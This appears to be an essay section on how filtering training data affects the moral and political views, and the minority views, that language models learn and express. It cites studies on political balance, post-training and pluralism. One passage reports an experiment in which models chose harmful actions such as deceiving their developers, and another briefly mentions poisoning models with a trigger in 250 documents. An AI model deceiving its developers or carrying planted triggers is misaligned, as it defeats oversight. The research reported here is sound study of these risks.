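Most of the words on a web page have little to do with the writer's opinion. Suppose a 500-word essay condemning affairs has a perplexity of 300. A second essay defends affairs in the same standard English, and the language model assigns ten of its words a tenth of the probability of the corresponding words in the first essay. Its perplexity is 300 × 10^(10/500), or about 314. A third essay condemns affairs in a dialect that the model has rarely seen, so each word is on average half as likely as in the first essay, and the perplexity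 is 600. A filter that removes essays with a perplexity above 400 would delete only the third, even though it expresses the more popular opinion.

For web text, this is a serious objection to the whole argument. It also fits Lucy and colleagues' finding that some filters favored atheists' pages.

Style and opinion can still be correlated. Suppose 1% of pages are in the dialect, and 30% of those pages defend a view that only 2% of other pages defend. Deleting every page in the dialect would lower the view's share of all pages from 2.3% to 2%. The view would remain in the data because most of the pages that defend it are in standard English, though the dialect speakers' own reasons for it may be lost. It would disappear with the dialect only if hardly anyone else defended it.

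### Whether filters shift the balance of opinion

Researchers have documented uneven removal of dialects, pages with blocklisted words and dissenting annotators. The evidence on political opinions is more reassuring. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open language models and used other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Developers pretrain such models on huge amounts of text, then post-train them on example conversations and preference pairs.

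| Dataset | Stage | Left- or right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 conversations | Post-training | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference pairs | Post-training | 2.3% | 4.46 |

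Dolmino 3 is more strictly filtered than Dolma 3, but its political balance is almost the same. Ceron and colleagues also measured whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as restricting migration. The four pretraining datasets leaned the same way on every issue, though how strongly they leaned differed on foreign and economic policy. The average correlation between the datasets was 0.96. The researchers conclude that filtering and curation largely preserve a collection's political direction.

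But left and right are both very large groups, so a filter could delete every opinion that only 2% of people hold without noticeably changing the balance between them. The study is therefore good evidence that filters don't tilt a dataset towards a party, but weak evidence about whether they remove minority values.

A developer who discards most of a web archive can also lose the rarest views even if the filter doesn't remove them at a higher rate than other views. If a filter keeps one page in ten regardless of content, it has a 35% chance of deleting every page that expresses a view found on only ten pages. For a view found on 100 pages, the chance is about 0.003%.

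### From training data to the finished model

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the training data with the models' own. They took 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, gave the models 72 versions of each statement, and collected 30 answers to each version. Across the eight policy issues, the correlation between a model's stances and those of its training documents averaged 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already at least 0.91 in the base model, which has only been pretrained, and reached 0.96 after training on example conversations.

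This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each correlation uses only eight data points, and the correlation for one model, Pythia, was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The datasets are also so similar that a model's stances would probably correlate even with datasets it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association, and that changing the data might not change the model to match.

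Other researchers have changed the data and looked for effects after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the training data discussed AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. The base model trained on unfiltered data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. This fell to 31% when the researchers used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, and to 9% when they instead added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, amounting to about 1% of the data.

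Part of the difference remained after identical post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But a model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI systems started out worse than the unfiltered model and ended up choosing harmful actions less often. Pretraining data can therefore have a lasting effect that is hard to predict. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and their questions were about how AI systems behave. Training data may not affect that behaviour in the same way as it affects moral or political views.

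Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, came closer to testing political opinions. They gave Llama 2, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, additional pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, followed by standard post-training in English. In almost 80% of cases, the model trained on only 6,400 of these articles answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a smaller effect, as did ordinary Chinese web pages.

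This experiment added thousands of documents with a coordinated message, whereas a filter usually removes scattered ones. But it suggests that a modest amount of text can strongly affect a model that was trained on little else in the same language. Small language communities have little text in the training data, so removing some of their pages may have more effect than removing the same number of English pages.

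*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. They trained four base models on one of two sets of example conversations and asked them 550 questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. On immigration, one set raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. The other set hardly changed neutrality and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues say later training on preference pairs did little because the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. But on climate change, two of the three training methods they compared raised support by 20 and 27 points.

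Bhatia and colleagues found that example conversations can quickly set a model's stance, but they did not vary the pretraining data, so they could not tell how much the opinions in that data matter. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that when the post-training datasets of models with different pretraining were swapped, the models overwhelmingly kept the biases they had acquired in pretraining. These were cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgement, so the finding may not apply to values.

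The two results are compatible if a model learns a range of views in pretraining and post-training mostly determines which ones it expresses. Filtering pretraining data would then have little effect on a chatbot's usual answer to a moral question, but more effect on whether it could explain a minority's answer when asked. None of these experiments removed a minority's writing and then tested for that ability, so the claim that losing such writing would weaken it remains an inference.

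### Three kinds of pluralism

A model can represent a minority value in several ways, and each needs different data. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism. The last column applies them to Pew's question about affairs, which 2% of Americans called acceptable.

| Kind | Definition | On affairs, the model would |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers to a question | Set out every view that counts as reasonable |
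| Steerable | Faithfully reflects a perspective that someone has specified | Defend affairs if a user asked for that perspective |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Call affairs acceptable in about 2% of its answers |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". A view with 2% support might not qualify, in which case a model with perfect Overton pluralism would leave it out even if nobody had filtered the data.

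Post-training seems to move models from distributional pluralism towards Overton pluralism. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2, sampling five answers to each. The base model mostly gave short answers that took one side, and the side could change between samples. The chat model gave much longer and more consistent answers, most of which presented both sides. Lake and colleagues found that base-model answers containing something the chat model had left out tended to be unhelpful. They concluded that the apparent loss of diversity came largely from dropping poor material and combining several answers into one.

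This is encouraging, but an answer can present "both sides" and still omit a minority value. For example, an answer that covered "wrong" and "not a moral issue" could count even if it left out "acceptable". The study also covered only English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it relied on GPT-4 to classify the answers.

Lake and colleagues also found that a base model with well-chosen examples and hints in its prompt could produce answers much like the chat model's. They take this as evidence that post-training draws on what a model already contains without adding much. If so, a view missing from the base model would also be missing from the chat model. They warn that their analysis doesn't cover such gaps.

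More recent work supports the finding that distributional pluralism declines. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-trained models match human behaviour less closely than their base models. The average difference was small, but it grew with successive generations of the Qwen models. Researchers have also begun to train models directly for Overton pluralism, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026).

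### How much rare data each kind needs

Overton pluralism needs the least data. A model has to learn that a view exists and what its supporters say for it, but not how many supporters it has. In principle, a few clear statements of the view would be enough.

Models don't learn everything in their training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into educational web pages and tested how many facts a very small model memorized. It memorized almost nothing when the biographies made up a quarter of the data or less, and began to improve only above 30%. At a share of 20%, it memorized almost nothing even after it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain that a model with limited capacity reduces its errors most by learning common patterns first. Larger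 models have more capacity, so they start learning the biographies at smaller shares.

Those percentages don't apply directly to minority values. The biographies contained 1.6 million facts, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to teach much larger models one simple trigger. The fact that some people find affairs acceptable is closer to the trigger in its simplicity. The detailed moral reasoning of a small religious community may be closer to the biographies, and a model could fail to learn it even if the developer filtered nothing. Gu and colleagues had some success with this problem by discarding a random part of the biographies, which let the model see each of the remaining ones more often.

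For steerable pluralism, a model needs enough material on a perspective to apply it to new questions. In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) improved models' alignment with diverse views using only 50 labelled examples. However, their models had already learned from enormous amounts of text, so a view absent from that text might need far more examples.

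Describing a group in the prompt takes even fewer resources but is less reliable. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports almost no statistically significant effects from doing this with reward models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that even when researchers have steered a model towards a group, its answers have often remained unrepresentative of that group.

Distributional pluralism depends on proportions, so it is the most sensitive to uneven filtering. If a filter deletes half of a minority's answers and none of the majority's, the minority's share falls by about half. To estimate a 2% share to within half a percentage point, a developer would need about 3,000 answers from a representative sample. Web text isn't representative even before filtering, because some people write far more online than others. Surveys are a better source of proportions, and collections such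 as Community Alignment can add data on which chatbot answers people prefer.

### Mill's argument and its limits

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case for hearing unpopular opinions. Mill argued that everyone else would have no more right to silence a single dissenter than the dissenter would have to silence them. The dissenter may be right, and people who suppress an opinion because they are sure it is false assume they can't be mistaken. More often, each side has part of the truth. Even an entirely false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend their beliefs forget the reasons for them and hold them as prejudices.

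Mill also thought people should hear an opponent's arguments from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest, not just from their own teachers. By that standard, counting the views that survive filtering understates the harm. If a filter removes what dissenters write and keeps what their critics write about them, a chatbot can still list the dissenting view, but probably in the weak form the critics gave it.

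His reasons don't depend on how many people hold an opinion, so they support Overton and steerable pluralism much more than distributional pluralism. If a model defended affairs in one conversation out of fifty, forty-nine users wouldn't see the argument, and the fiftieth would see only that side.

Mill thought that suppressing an opinion harmed its opponents even more than its holders, because the opponents lost the chance to correct or sharpen their own views. Filtering an opinion out of training data could take that chance away from users who rely on a chatbot for an overview of a moral question, even though the people who hold the opinion can still publish it online.

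A better objection is that some rare views are abusive, false or planted. Ceron and colleagues argue that giving every opinion an equal chance to flourish could violate human rights, and give the defense of Nazism as an example. Sorensen and colleagues warn that presenting many views side by side can create false balance, and that a model that copies a population's opinions will also copy the harmful ones. Mill also accepted limits on free speech. He thought a newspaper should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

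Developers therefore have to choose, but they can decide what to include in the training data separately from what the model should output. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text grew, but they also became better at recognising toxicity. Including some of this text let the researchers steer the models away from toxic output more effectively, though the benefit reversed when the share grew too large. The experiment doesn't show that abusive text is harmless in a commercial model, but it weakens the assumption that developers must delete whatever they don't want a chatbot to repeat.

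The same approach works less well for planted text, which can influence a model without anyone noticing. Mill's argument is also a weak reason to keep such text, because the person who posted it may not believe what it says. Deleting a planted comment loses nothing if sincere people have made the same point elsewhere.

### Who decides which rare views count

Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people on which answers are reasonable and setting a minimum level of support. This is easy to explain and apply, but it moves the outlier filter's threshold from the training data to the poll. Whether a view passed would again depend on which country the developer polled.

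A poll is still much better than counting web pages, because it counts each person once. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. In a large open collection of Chinese web text, Waight and colleagues found that 3% to 24% of the documents mentioning a given political leader or institution matched state-coordinated news. Only 12% of all the documents they matched came from a known government or news website, so blocking official sources would miss most of the copies. A filter based on frequency would treat the government's message as normal and might discard a sincere critic's writing as an outlier.

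Experts can judge views by evidence instead of popularity. This works best for factual disputes, where the evidence may support a rare opinion over a common one. On moral questions, experts have no comparable body of evidence, and their confidence can mislead them. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a panel of psychiatrists in 1960 could have dismissed as unscientific the view that it is not a disorder, which many people now take for granted. Sorensen and colleagues add that expert review is hard to scale to the number of questions people ask a chatbot.

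Developers could also involve the public, for example by asking a randomly chosen panel to discuss which views a model should be able to explain. Unlike poll respondents, panel members can question one another's reasons. But a random panel can miss people with rare views, just as a trusted dataset can miss small groups, so developers would have to choose some members for their views or backgrounds.

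A written summary of the discussion can also leave out minority views. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten public questions and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, even though the models had been given them. A developer using a panel would need to let dissenting members check or write their own part of the report. As when checking a trusted dataset, the panel should judge whether people hold a view sincerely and can give reasons for it, not whether the view is right.
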